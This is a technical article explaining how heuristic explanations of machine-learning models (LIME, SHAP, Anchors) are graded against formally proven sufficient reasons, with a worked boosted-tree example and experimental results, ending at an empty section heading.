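# Measuring heuristic explanations of machine-learning models against formal sufficient reasons

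## Two kinds of explanation and how they are computed

In machine learning, a local explanation is an account of why a trained model gave a particular prediction for a particular input. It usually identifies which features, or recorded properties of the input, mattered to the prediction or were enough to produce it. People can read a small decision tree directly, but not an ensemble of several hundred trees or a neural network, and since the mid-2010s researchers have built separate tools to explain the predictions of these larger models.

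The best-known explanation tools, LIME, SHAP and Anchors, treat the model as a black box. They run it on altered copies of the input and generalise from the outputs. The resulting explanations are heuristic, meaning that they may be true of the model but are not proven. Formal methods translate the model's internals into logic and prove that certain feature values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. Since 2019, several research groups have used such proofs as a standard for grading heuristic explanations. The meaning of these grades depends heavily on definitions and on sampling details that are easy to overlook.

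### LIME and SHAP: a score for every feature

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple linear model. LIME first represents the input as a set of on/off switches, for example one for each word of a text. It leaves a random selection of switches on, turns the rest off, converts the result back into an ordinary input and records the model's output. After repeating this many times, it fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original. The explanation is the linear model's coefficients, which are positive for features that supported the prediction and negative for features that counted against it. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes the same scheme for images and tables.

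SHAP also returns one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the numbers from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Let val(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the values they have in the input and the others vary. With d features in all, the score of feature i is

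φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how much the average output moves when feature i appears, and average that movement over all possible orders.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. A variant called KernelSHAP samples on/off patterns instead, fills the switched-off features with reference values, and fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does. It differs from LIME in its weights, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives in full. With seven features, the formula gives a pattern with one feature switched on ten times the weight of a pattern with three. With these weights, KernelSHAP would return the exact Shapley values if it used every pattern, but it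 returns an estimate when it uses a sample. Another variant, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to compute the values exactly and in reasonable time. Even an exact Shapley value does not prove that any group of features fixes the prediction.

The scores also depend on the reference point, which supplies the values of features that are "switched off". Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies x₁ by x₂, evaluated at the input (1, 1). The correct scores split the credit equally between the two features if the reference point is (0, 0), but give all of it to the second feature if the reference point is (1, 0).

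### Anchors: a rule that nearly always holds

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, found that users could not tell how far its linear explanations applied beyond the given input. To address this, they presented a method two years later in *Anchors* (2018) that outputs an if-then rule. For a model that predicts income from census data, one such rule is "if a person has no capital gain or loss and has never married, predict an income of at most $50,000."

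Anchors accepts a rule A for an input x when the rule's precision reaches a threshold:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ) ≥ 0.95, with z drawn from D(z | A).

Here f is the model and D(z | A) is a distribution over inputs that satisfy the rule. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues build this distribution from a validation dataset. Anchors fixes the values in the rule and takes all the other values together from a single row of the dataset. The other features therefore keep the correlations they have in real rows, and Anchors never draws a combination of them that is missing from the dataset. A rule can reach 100 per cent precision in this sense even if the model makes a different prediction on inputs that satisfy the rule but that Anchors could not draw.

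Because Anchors only estimates precision, it requires the probability that a rule's true precision is at least 0.95 to be at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. A bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among competing options, allocates samples to the candidate rules. Among the rules that meet the precision requirement, Anchors selects the one with the highest coverage, the share of inputs drawn from D that satisfy the rule.

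Some implementations depart from this recipe. The documentation for the software library Alibi lists the same default threshold of 0.95 but a default beam size of one, so the search carries a single candidate forward. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), which studied Anchors on text, reports that the default code looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, on the reasoning that short rules tend to cover more. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a precursor by the inventors of Anchors, also sought the shortest rule, and it already drew whole rows from the dataset and aimed at 95 per cent precision. Two researchers who both report results for Anchors may therefore have run somewhat different searches.

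### Sufficient reasons

The formal counterpart drops the sampling. Write F for the input space, meaning all combinations of feature values whether or not they occur in data, and κ(x) for the class that the model assigns to x. Take an instance v with prediction c. In the definitions that Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use, a set S of features is a sufficient set if

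for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that loses its guarantee if any feature is removed. Many papers call it an abductive explanation (AXp), and others call it a prime implicant explanation. A counterexample is an input that agrees with v on every feature in S but receives a different prediction. One counterexample is enough to show that S is not sufficient.

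Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, also writes the condition as a probability, which makes it easy to compare with Anchors. S is sufficient if the probability of the same prediction, given the values in S, is 1 when every point in the input space is weighted equally. Anchors requires a probability of only 0.95 and draws its inputs from data. An Anchors rule may fail because of either difference, and much of the later argument over how to read the grades depends on which one caused the failure.

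### A model small enough to check by hand

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) illustrate the definitions in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* with a deliberately tiny model. They trained it with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees. In a boosted-tree model, many small decision trees each add a number to the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The data come from Zoo, a textbook dataset that describes animals by 17 features and sorts them into seven classes. The model has one tree per class, and each tree contains a single test.

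| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Score for the pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
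| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 |

The dataset records the number of legs, but the model uses only whether an animal has six, so "six legs" is a yes/no feature. The pit viper has a tail, a backbone and venom, and none of the other four properties. Its highest score is 0.0290, and the model classifies it as a reptile.

The reptile score can never exceed 0.0290, and changing any one of five values would lift another class above that. Feathers would raise the bird score to 0.2853, milk the mammal score to 0.3615, fins the fish score to 0.1946, six legs the bug score to 0.1842, and the lack of a backbone the invertebrate score to 0.1088. Every set of values that guarantees the reptile result must therefore include all five of the original values, which are no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins and not six legs.

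Those five are not quite enough. If tail and venomous are both free, an animal with neither scores 0.0079 as an amphibian and −0.0445 as a reptile, and the prediction changes. Fixing either one closes the gap. With a tail, the amphibian score stays at −0.0547, below even the lowest reptile score. With venom, the reptile score stays at 0.0290, above even the highest amphibian score. The pit viper thus has exactly two sufficient reasons, of six features each:

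- no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs, tail
- no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs, venomous

The sufficient reasons for "reptile" are long because the model predicts that class for only three of the 128 combinations of the seven features. For a bear, "milk" by itself is a sufficient reason, because milk alone gives the mammal class 0.3615, more than any other class can reach. For the pit viper, Anchors returned a rule of four conditions (no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins), two of which concern features that the model does not use.

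### Contrastive explanations and the link between the two

A sufficient reason answers the question "why this prediction?". The matching question, "why not another one?", leads to the contrastive explanation (CXp). A set S passes the basic test if changing only the features in S can change the prediction:

there is an x in F with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in S, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing their values, while keeping the other features fixed, can change the model's prediction. Not every change to those features has to change the prediction.

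For the pit viper, the table gives six such explanations. Five contain a single feature each: feathers, milk, backbone, fins, and six legs. Changing any one of these features changes the predicted class. The sixth is the pair tail and venomous. Removing only the tail leaves the amphibian score at 0.0079, below the reptile score of 0.0290. Removing only the venom lowers the reptile score to −0.0445, still above the next-highest score, −0.0537 for mammal. Removing both changes the prediction to amphibian.

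The two lists determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the sufficient reasons for a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. For the pit viper, five of the six contrastive explanations are single features, and the sixth is the pair tail and venomous. A minimal hitting set therefore contains those five features and either tail or venomous, which gives the two sufficient reasons. Conversely, a minimal set that hits both sufficient reasons is either one of the five features they share or the pair tail and venomous, which gives the six contrastive explanations.

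The main idea of the proof is that if a set S is not sufficient, some counterexample agrees with v on all of S and so changes only features outside S. S is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The 2020 paper derives the theorem from 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems, and this connection also provides algorithms that list all sufficient reasons for a prediction instead of just one. The theorem also implies that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason if and only if it occurs in some contrastive explanation. Such a feature is called relevant. Of the 17 features in the dataset, only the seven in the table are relevant to the prediction for the pit viper.

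### Why the model must become a formula

The Zoo model has so few possible inputs that a computer could try them all. A model with 50 yes/no features would have about a million billion, and a feature measured on a continuous scale can take infinitely many values. In such cases, running the model can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. To prove that, a program has to reason about the model without running it on each input, which requires a description of the model in a language with precise rules.

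*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) states the two requirements: the model must be expressible as a set of constraints, and a reasoner must be able to decide what follows from them. A reasoner here is a program that either proves a logical statement or returns a counterexample. SAT solvers handle formulas over yes/no variables, SMT solvers add arithmetic, and mixed integer programming solvers handle linear inequalities over whole and real numbers. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) stresses that these tools solve their problems exactly, given enough time. The worst cases are very hard, but modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables.

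Boosted trees are easy to translate into constraints. The Zoo encoding has a yes/no variable for each feature, a number for each tree's contribution and a number for each class score. Each path from root to leaf becomes an implication, so the amphibian tree becomes "tail implies r₁ = −0.0547" and "no tail implies r₁ = 0.0079". Further constraints add up the contributions for each class. The prediction "reptile" becomes six inequalities that put the reptile score above each of the others. For a neural network, the earlier of these two lines of work used mixed integer constraints, with an extra yes/no variable per unit to record whether it is switched off.

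To translate the model into a formula, a formal method needs the model's complete internals, whereas LIME, Anchors and KernelSHAP only need to be able to call the model. The resulting proof is about the formula, so it applies to the model only if the formula encodes the model faithfully.

### The deletion algorithm

Once the formula exists, computing a sufficient reason takes one pass through the features:

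1. Start with all the feature values of the instance. Together they fix the prediction trivially.
2. Pick a feature not yet tested and tentatively drop it from the set.
3. Ask the reasoner for an input that agrees with the instance on the remaining features but receives a different prediction.
4. If the reasoner proves that no such input exists, leave the feature out for good. If it returns one, put the feature back.
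5. Repeat until every feature has had its turn, and return what remains.

One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If removing a feature early on made the set insufficient, removing it later, when the set is smaller, would too. Each feature therefore needs only one test, and the number of calls to the reasoner equals the number of features.

For the pit viper, the algorithm tests the features in the order feathers, milk, backbone, venomous, fins, six legs, tail. Freeing feathers lets the bird class win, so the algorithm keeps that feature fixed, and it keeps milk and backbone for similar reasons. Freeing venomous can lower the reptile score to as low as −0.0445, but with everything else still fixed, no rival class exceeds −0.0537. The reasoner confirms that the prediction is still guaranteed, so the algorithm drops venomous. It keeps fins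 and six legs. It also keeps tail, because with venomous already free, an animal without a tail could be classified as an amphibian. The result is the first of the two sufficient reasons, which is also the one that Ignatiev and colleagues print for this animal. If the algorithm had tested tail before venomous, it would have dropped tail and returned the second. A study that computes one sufficient reason per prediction therefore makes a choice, often based only on the order in which the features are stored.

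The result is minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but a shorter sufficient reason may exist. Finding the shortest one is harder. The abduction paper's method proposes the smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with every set in a growing collection, then uses the reasoner to check whether the proposed set is sufficient. If the reasoner finds a counterexample, the method adds the set of features on which it differs from the instance to the collection and tries again. It stops at the first sufficient set, which in the worst case takes exponentially many checks.

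### Turning scores into sets

An Anchors rule is already a set of feature values, so a reasoner can check it with one query. The rule is incorrect if a counterexample exists, redundant if it is sufficient but has a condition that could be removed, and correct if it is sufficient and minimal.

No single input can contradict a list of scores. If LIME gives milk 0.4 and tail 0.1, the list contains no prediction for any other animal. LIME's linear model does give predictions for new inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues used them to compare LIME with Anchors. For boosted trees trained on the census data, a simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every test row predicted the model's output correctly 81.0 per cent of the time. A simulated user with Anchors was correct 96.2 per cent of the time, but answered only where the rule applied, on average in 9.7 per cent of the rows. This test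 measures agreement on available data. To test for sufficiency, a researcher must first use the scores to select a set of features.

One way is to keep the k features with the highest scores. Whether the resulting set is correct or redundant then depends on k. For the pit viper, any set of five or fewer features is incorrect, and the full set of seven is redundant. Of the seven possible sets of six, two are correct and the other five are incorrect. In a study of boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues set k to the size of a sufficient reason they had already computed for the same instance. This favors LIME, because the right length is supplied by the same method used to evaluate its sets, and it also limits how often those sets can be redundant. Lopardo and colleagues similarly compared an anchor of a given length with the same number of top-ranked words in a linear text classifier.

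The other way is to keep every feature whose score has the sign that supports the prediction. This avoids having to choose k, but the length of the set then depends on how many features the method gives small scores with that sign. If there are many, the set is long, which makes it more likely to be sufficient but also more likely to contain redundant features.

Both conversions depend on which output the scores refer to, and the Zoo model is an extreme example. Applying SHAP to the reptile score alone gives venomous all the credit, because only the venomous tree feeds that score and a feature that never changes an output has a Shapley value of zero. The five features that both sufficient reasons share receive no credit. The sign rule then returns the set "venomous", which is not sufficient because the model classifies a venomous animal with feathers as a bird. The top-six rule must fill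 five places from six features tied at zero. SHAP has divided the reptile score correctly, but the prediction depends on how that score compares with six others.

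## Testing LIME, Anchors and SHAP on boosted trees

In the 2019 paper that introduced the Zoo example, Ignatiev and colleagues also ran the check on models of a practical size. They were the first to evaluate LIME and Anchors against proofs that cover the whole input space. They trained a boosted-tree model on each of five tabular datasets, explained every distinct row with both tools, and passed each explanation to a program called XPlainer, which encodes the trees as constraints and runs the SMT solver Z3 on them.

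Three of the datasets come from the paper on Anchors. Adult contains census data on income, lending records whether loans on the Lending Club website went bad, and recidivism covers people released from North Carolina prisons in 1978 and 1980. Ignatiev and colleagues added compas, on criminal defendants' likelihood of reoffending, and german, which sorts credit applicants into good and bad risks. Each model had 50 trees per class, of depth 3, and was trained on a random 80 per cent of the rows. Using more or deeper trees did not significantly improve accuracy. Because a model gives the same output for identical rows, the researchers explained each of the 15,467 distinct inputs across the five datasets once.

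### One query, then a repair or a reduction

XPlainer first checks the explanation with one query to the reasoner. If the reasoner returns a counterexample, the explanation is incorrect, and XPlainer tries to repair it. Otherwise XPlainer runs the deletion algorithm on the explanation's own features, which shows whether the explanation is redundant or correct. The 2019 paper called incorrect explanations optimistic, redundant ones pessimistic and correct ones realistic. Ignatiev's short 2020 summary, *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, switched to the plainer labels used here.

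For the pit viper, Anchors returned the rule "if no hair, no milk, not toothed and no fins, predict reptile". A toad satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has neither a tail nor venom. The rule is incorrect. Finding this counterexample doesn't require a solver, because the toad is in the Zoo dataset. Ignatiev mentions many similar cases.

No tree in the model tests for hair or teeth, while feathers, backbone, legs, tail and venom, which can change the prediction, are missing from the rule. Anchors can pick up an unused feature because it samples whole rows. Animals without hair differ from animals with hair in many other ways, so the condition "no hair" changes the mix of rows that Anchors draws, and this can raise the estimated precision. (Ignatiev and colleagues print the condition on teeth as "not toothed" here and as "toothed" in a later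 passage. The counterexample stands either way, since they list the same value for both animals.)

To repair a rule, XPlainer starts from all the input's feature values and runs the deletion algorithm, testing the features outside the rule first and the rule's own features last. A feature is easier to drop early in the pass, when most other values are still fixed, so this order tends to preserve the original rule. For the pit viper, XPlainer first drops venomous and the features outside the rule that no tree tests, and keeps feathers, backbone, legs and tail. Of the rule's four conditions, it then drops hair and teeth and keeps milk and fins. The result is the six-feature sufficient reason that includes the tail.

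This kind of repair may not make the smallest possible change to the rule. Finding the sufficient reason closest to a given rule is a much harder problem. For the pit viper, no sufficient reason is closer to the rule than the repaired one, because both of its sufficient reasons contain milk and fins and neither contains hair or teeth.

### The grades

The LIME and Anchors figures below date from 2019, and Ignatiev added those for SHAP in the 2020 summary.

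| Dataset (distinct inputs) | Tool | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (5,579) | LIME | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| | Anchors | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| | SHAP | 70.7% | 10.2% | 19.1% |
| Lending (4,414) | LIME | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| | Anchors | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| | SHAP | 17.0% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| Recidivism (3,696) | LIME | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| | Anchors | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
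| | SHAP | 85.9% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| Compas (778) | LIME | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| | Anchors | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| | SHAP | 60.4% | 27.8% | 11.8% |
| German (1,000) | LIME | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| | Anchors | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| | SHAP | 63.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |

The share of incorrect explanations depended far more on the dataset than on the tool. On every dataset except lending, each tool gave incorrect explanations for at least 60 per cent of the inputs. Anchors did best of the three on lending, where 97.0 per cent of its rules were correct, and worst on german, where 99.7 per cent were incorrect. Across all 15,467 inputs, the incorrect shares were about 64 per cent for Anchors, 61 for LIME and 58 for SHAP.

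The redundant shares are easy to misread because XPlainer looks for superfluous features only in explanations that pass the first query. The pit viper rule would count as incorrect but not as redundant, although two of its four conditions are useless. Anchors has low redundant shares largely because few of its rules passed. On german, only three in a thousand did, and XPlainer could shorten two of those three. SHAP's sets for german passed 370 times in a thousand, and XPlainer could shorten all of them. Counting every sufficient explanation as correct would therefore give SHAP 37.0 per cent on german, where Ignatiev gives it zero.

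### Anchors rules are usually too short

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared the length of each Anchors rule with the length of the sufficient reason XPlainer produced by repairing or reducing it. They did this once with the deletion algorithm and once with the slower search for a smallest reason. The table gives the average number of features, with the range in brackets.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Anchors rule | After deletion | Smallest reason |
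|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 2.8 (1–11) | 4.2 (1–11) | 3.9 (1–11) |
| Lending | 9 | 1.3 (1–5) | 1.4 (1–6) | 1.4 (1–6) |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3.3 (2–14) | 6.0 (4–11) | 5.5 (4–11) |
| Compas | 11 | 2.2 (1–11) | 4.4 (2–9) | 3.6 (2–9) |
| German | 21 | 2.2 (1–21) | 9.0 (5–15) | 6.3 (3–15) |

The minimum lengths alone explain many of the failures. On german, the search for smallest reasons never returned fewer than three features, so every Anchors rule with one or two conditions had to be incorrect. On recidivism, the minimum was four, but the average Anchors rule had 3.3 conditions.

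The average Anchors rule and the average smallest reason differ by 0.1 features on lending, 1.1 on adult, 1.4 on compas, 2.2 on recidivism and 4.1 on german. Anchors' share of incorrect explanations rises in the same order. Five datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, but the pattern fits the way Anchors works. Once a rule reaches the precision threshold, the procedure does not favour adding a condition that would only exclude rare exceptions.

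Anchors does well on lending because the predictions there depend on so few features. When only one or two features determine a prediction, sampling is likely to find them. Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a larger model on the same data, likewise found that a very high or very low credit score determines the prediction.

A few Anchors rules are instead too specific. The longest ones on compas and german list all 11 and all 21 features, respectively. Such a rule is trivially sufficient, but it applies only to the input it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that predictions near a decision boundary could need very specific rules. In their example, the model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions.

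### The cost of checking

Ignatiev and colleagues report the following average times per input, in seconds.

| Step | Adult | Lending | Recidivism | Compas | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain with LIME | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Explain with Anchors | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Check | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 1.33 |
| Repair | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 8.26 |
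| Reduce | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.89 |
| Repair to smallest | 1.58 | 0.37 | 1.18 | 0.23 | 63.02 |
| Reduce to smallest | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 7.14 |

On four of the datasets, checking an explanation took less time than producing it. On German, a check took more than three times as long as running Anchors. Repairing an explanation to the smallest reason took about a minute there, because for this kind of repair XPlainer sets the faulty rule aside and computes a reason from scratch.

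Formal methods have since become faster. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2022), Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues replaced the SMT solver with a MaxSAT solver, which finds the assignment that satisfies the greatest total weight of conditions. For each other class, the solver computes the largest lead that class could gain over the predicted one while the chosen features stay fixed. If that lead is negative for every other class, the features are sufficient. They tested this on 21 other datasets, with 50 trees per class of depth 3 or 4. The new method averaged 3.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 16.7 for the 2019 method and 10.2 for Anchors. Its slowest case took 42 seconds, compared with almost 25 minutes for the 2019 method and about eight and a half minutes for Anchors. For boosted trees of this size, computing a proven explanation need not take longer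 than computing a heuristic one.

### How the design shapes the grades

Ignatiev and colleagues set the length of each LIME explanation to that of an existing sufficient reason for the same input. LIME therefore used about nine features on the german dataset, while Anchors, which determines its own number of features, used 2.2. LIME has a lower share of incorrect explanations than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but this is only weak evidence about which tool identifies the right features, because LIME's feature sets were so much larger.

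The supplied length also limits the share of LIME's sets that are redundant, because a set of that length can be redundant only if the input has a shorter sufficient reason. The share was 0.4 per cent on lending, where the deletion algorithm's reasons are on average as short as the smallest ones, and 14.6 per cent on german, where they are on average 2.7 features longer. If the researchers had supplied the length of a smallest reason instead, no LIME set could have been redundant, but more would probably have been incorrect because they would have contained fewer features.

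Ignatiev's summary does not give the rule that turned SHAP's scores into sets. In the documentation for *XReason*, a later version of XPlainer, LIME requires a length, while SHAP's sets have no length limit by default. If the 2020 experiment used that default, SHAP's sets may have been longer than LIME's. Longer sets would explain why SHAP had a lower share of incorrect explanations on recidivism, compas and german, and a higher share of redundant ones on every dataset.

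For all three tools, one counterexample anywhere in the input space makes an explanation incorrect, however rare that counterexample is. An Anchors rule with two conditions on german leaves 19 features free. Even if each of those had only two possible values, the prediction would have to be the same for all 524,288 combinations. The model predicts "reptile" for only 3 of the 32 combinations of the tested properties that the pit viper rule leaves open, but a rule that failed on one combination in half a million would also count as incorrect. The 2019 study did not count how many inputs contradict each rule, so its percentages give the share of explanations that have exceptions, not how common those exceptions are.

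The figures also come from a single experiment. Several later papers by members of the same group cite the 2019 percentages without repeating the experiment. The *XReason* documentation says that a new run should give similar numbers but is unlikely to reproduce them exactly, because training involves randomness.

### Is it fair to test a local explanation globally?

One objection is that the inventors of these tools never promised a guarantee over the whole input space. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that when an anchor applies, the prediction is "(almost) always the same", and they measured this on real data. In their experiments with boosted trees, anchors had an average precision of 94.8 per cent on the recidivism test rows and 99.3 per cent on the lending rows. Ignatiev and colleagues found 99.4 per cent of the recidivism rules incorrect. The two groups trained different models, but both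 recidivism figures could be true of the same one, because a rule that matches the model's prediction for 95 of every 100 real people it covers is still incorrect by the formal standard if it fails for any possible input.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people can use such rules. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output on new rows, and allowed them to answer "I don't know". On the adult dataset, 54.8 per cent of the predictions the students made without an explanation were correct. This precision rose to 68.3 per cent after one LIME explanation and 100 per cent after one anchor. With a second anchor, the students made more predictions, but their precision fell to 87.4 per cent. On the recidivism dataset, precision rose to around 98 per cent with either one LIME explanation or one anchor.

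Ignatiev and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they are not surprised that explanations computed in a small neighborhood fail elsewhere. But they reply that people consult explanations to learn how a model behaves, and cannot learn this from an explanation that does not reflect the model's real properties. In the 2020 summary, Ignatiev questioned how useful a merely local explanation is to a human decision maker. The student experiment partly resolves this doubt, at least for inputs that resemble the data.

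Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, make the same reply with a story about two friends who apply to a bank for loans. The bank approves one application and declines the other, but its software gives both friends the same explanation, their age range and income range. They add that similar situations arose up to 99.7 per cent of the time, which is the share of Anchors' rules that were incorrect on the german dataset. This overstates the finding, because the reasoner showed only that for 99.7 per cent of the rules some combination of feature values satisfies the rule and receives the other prediction. It did not show that a real applicant has those values, or that Anchors would give that applicant the same rule. Ribeiro and colleagues had considered a related case, in which two anchors with different predictions apply to one input. They thought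 it unlikely because of the precision requirement, and suggested alerting the user if it happened.

A third reply is based on the definition of an anchor. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, quotes the inventors of anchors as saying that once the rule holds, changes to the other features "do not matter". He argues that the rule should therefore pass the test for a sufficient set. But the quoted sentence also contains the word "locally", and the next sentence in the original paper qualifies the claim with "(almost) always", so the full definition does not imply that an anchor will pass this test.

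Calling an explanation "local" is a better defense for some tools than for others. An anchor applies to every input that meets its conditions, and Ribeiro and colleagues present this clear scope as its main advantage over LIME. The toad meets all the conditions of the pit viper rule, so its differences from pit vipers do not excuse the failure. One can still defend the anchor by saying that its exceptions are rare in the data. LIME is easier to defend because it never presents a set of features as sufficient. The researchers built that set from its scores, and an "incorrect" grade means that the top-scoring features do not fix the prediction, not that LIME's linear model fits poorly near the input.

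The remaining dispute is mostly about which inputs should count. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that training data may misrepresent the inputs a model will meet in use, and that those inputs can change over time. A rule that held for 95 per cent of last year's applicants may do worse next year, whereas a sufficient reason holds for as long as the model stays the same. However, the 2019 test admits combinations that no person could have. XPlainer's encoding gives each person exactly one marital status and one family relationship, but it lets the solver use a husband who has never married as a counterexample. Marques-Silva concedes that the results could be criticised for this. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) took account of which combinations can occur, and far more of the heuristic explanations passed.

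## Counting how often an Anchors rule holds

The boosted-tree experiment showed how many rules have exceptions, but not how common those exceptions are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how often the rules fail in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, also from 2019. They tested only Anchors, because no other tool came with its own quality score. Anchors estimates each rule's precision, which is how often the rule holds. Narodytska and colleagues also computed the precision from a formula for the model and compared the two values.

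### From one counterexample to a count

A SAT solver decides whether a formula has a solution, meaning a choice of values that makes it true. A model counter finds how many solutions there are. (The name comes from logic, where "model" means a solution.) Narodytska and colleagues combine three formulas. The first describes the classifier and has a variable s for the predicted class, the second describes the rule A, and the third describes which inputs are allowed. If P is the combination of the three, c is the original prediction and # stands for the number of solutions, the precision is

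prec(A) = #(P and s = c) / #(P).

The denominator counts the allowed inputs that satisfy the rule, and the numerator counts those that also receive the prediction c.

One can do the count for the Zoo model by hand. The Anchors rule for the pit viper fixes only two of the features the model tests, milk and fins. The other five (feathers, six legs, backbone, tail and venomous) are free, which gives 32 combinations. The model predicts "reptile" only if the animal has no feathers, does not have six legs, has a backbone, and has a tail or venom or both. Three combinations meet these conditions, so the precision is 3/32, or about 9 per cent. Features the model never tests multiply both counts by the same number, so they do not affect the precision.

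The rule is four conditions short of being sufficient. Adding "backbone" raises its precision to 3/16, then adding "no feathers" raises it to 3/8, and adding "not six legs" raises it to 3/4. The rule now includes all five features that the two sufficient reasons share, but its precision is still well below the 95 per cent required by Anchors. Adding either "tail" or "venomous" raises the precision to 1.

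A rule's precision should also be compared with a baseline, the share of all inputs that get the same prediction. The model predicts "reptile" for only 3 of the 128 combinations, or 2.3 per cent, so the rule's 9 per cent precision means it makes that prediction about four times as likely. A precision of 70 per cent means little if the model gives the same prediction to 70 per cent of all inputs. Narodytska and colleagues do not report this baseline for their models.

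### Anchors on binarized neural networks

The models were binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every signal between layers is either +1 or −1. Each unit adds up its inputs, some with their signs reversed, and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Because the sum is a whole number, rounding the threshold up to a whole number doesn't change the output. The unit therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its inputs, after the sign reversals, are +1, and this condition has a standard encoding for SAT solvers.

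Narodytska and colleagues trained one network on each of three datasets: adult, lending and recidivism. Each network had three internal blocks and an output block, with about 25 units per layer. Their accuracies were 0.82, 0.83 and 0.63, similar to those of the boosted trees in the original Anchors experiments. The formulas for even these small networks had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses.

The researchers then ran Anchors on 300 randomly chosen test inputs per dataset, with the usual threshold of 0.95, and estimated each rule's precision with the counter ApproxMC3. They first allowed every combination of feature values. In a second experiment, they allowed only inputs that satisfy the rule and differ from the original input in at most half of the remaining features.

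| Dataset | Precision reported by Anchors | Mean gap, all inputs | Mean gap, near inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Lending | about 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | about 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On adult, then, about a third of the combinations that satisfy an average rule receive the other prediction. Lending gives the best result, as it did for boosted trees. Anchors had a higher share of incorrect rules on recidivism than on adult for boosted trees, but here the mean gap is larger on adult. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but a dataset where nearly every rule has exceptions is not necessarily the one where exceptions are most common.

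Ignatiev's 2020 summary reports slightly different results for the same experiment. Average precision over all inputs is 0.67 for adult, 0.87 for lending and 0.75 for recidivism. Near the original input, it is 0.81, 0.92 and 0.80 respectively. Subtracting these averages from 0.99 gives gaps 0.01 or 0.02 smaller than those in the table. The summary's text also mentions gaps of 0.25 for adult and 0.1 for lending, which match neither set of results but are close to the midpoint between the two. These differences don't change the order of the datasets.

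Narodytska and colleagues expected Anchors to do better close to the original input, and it did, though the improvement was large only on adult. Their definition of "near" is broad. Suppose a rule leaves nine yes/no features free. Of the 512 possible combinations, 256 differ from the original in at most four features and therefore count as near, and 126 of these differ in exactly four. The second experiment therefore mostly tests inputs near the edge of the neighborhood and provides little evidence about inputs that differ in only one or two features.

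### How accurate the counts are

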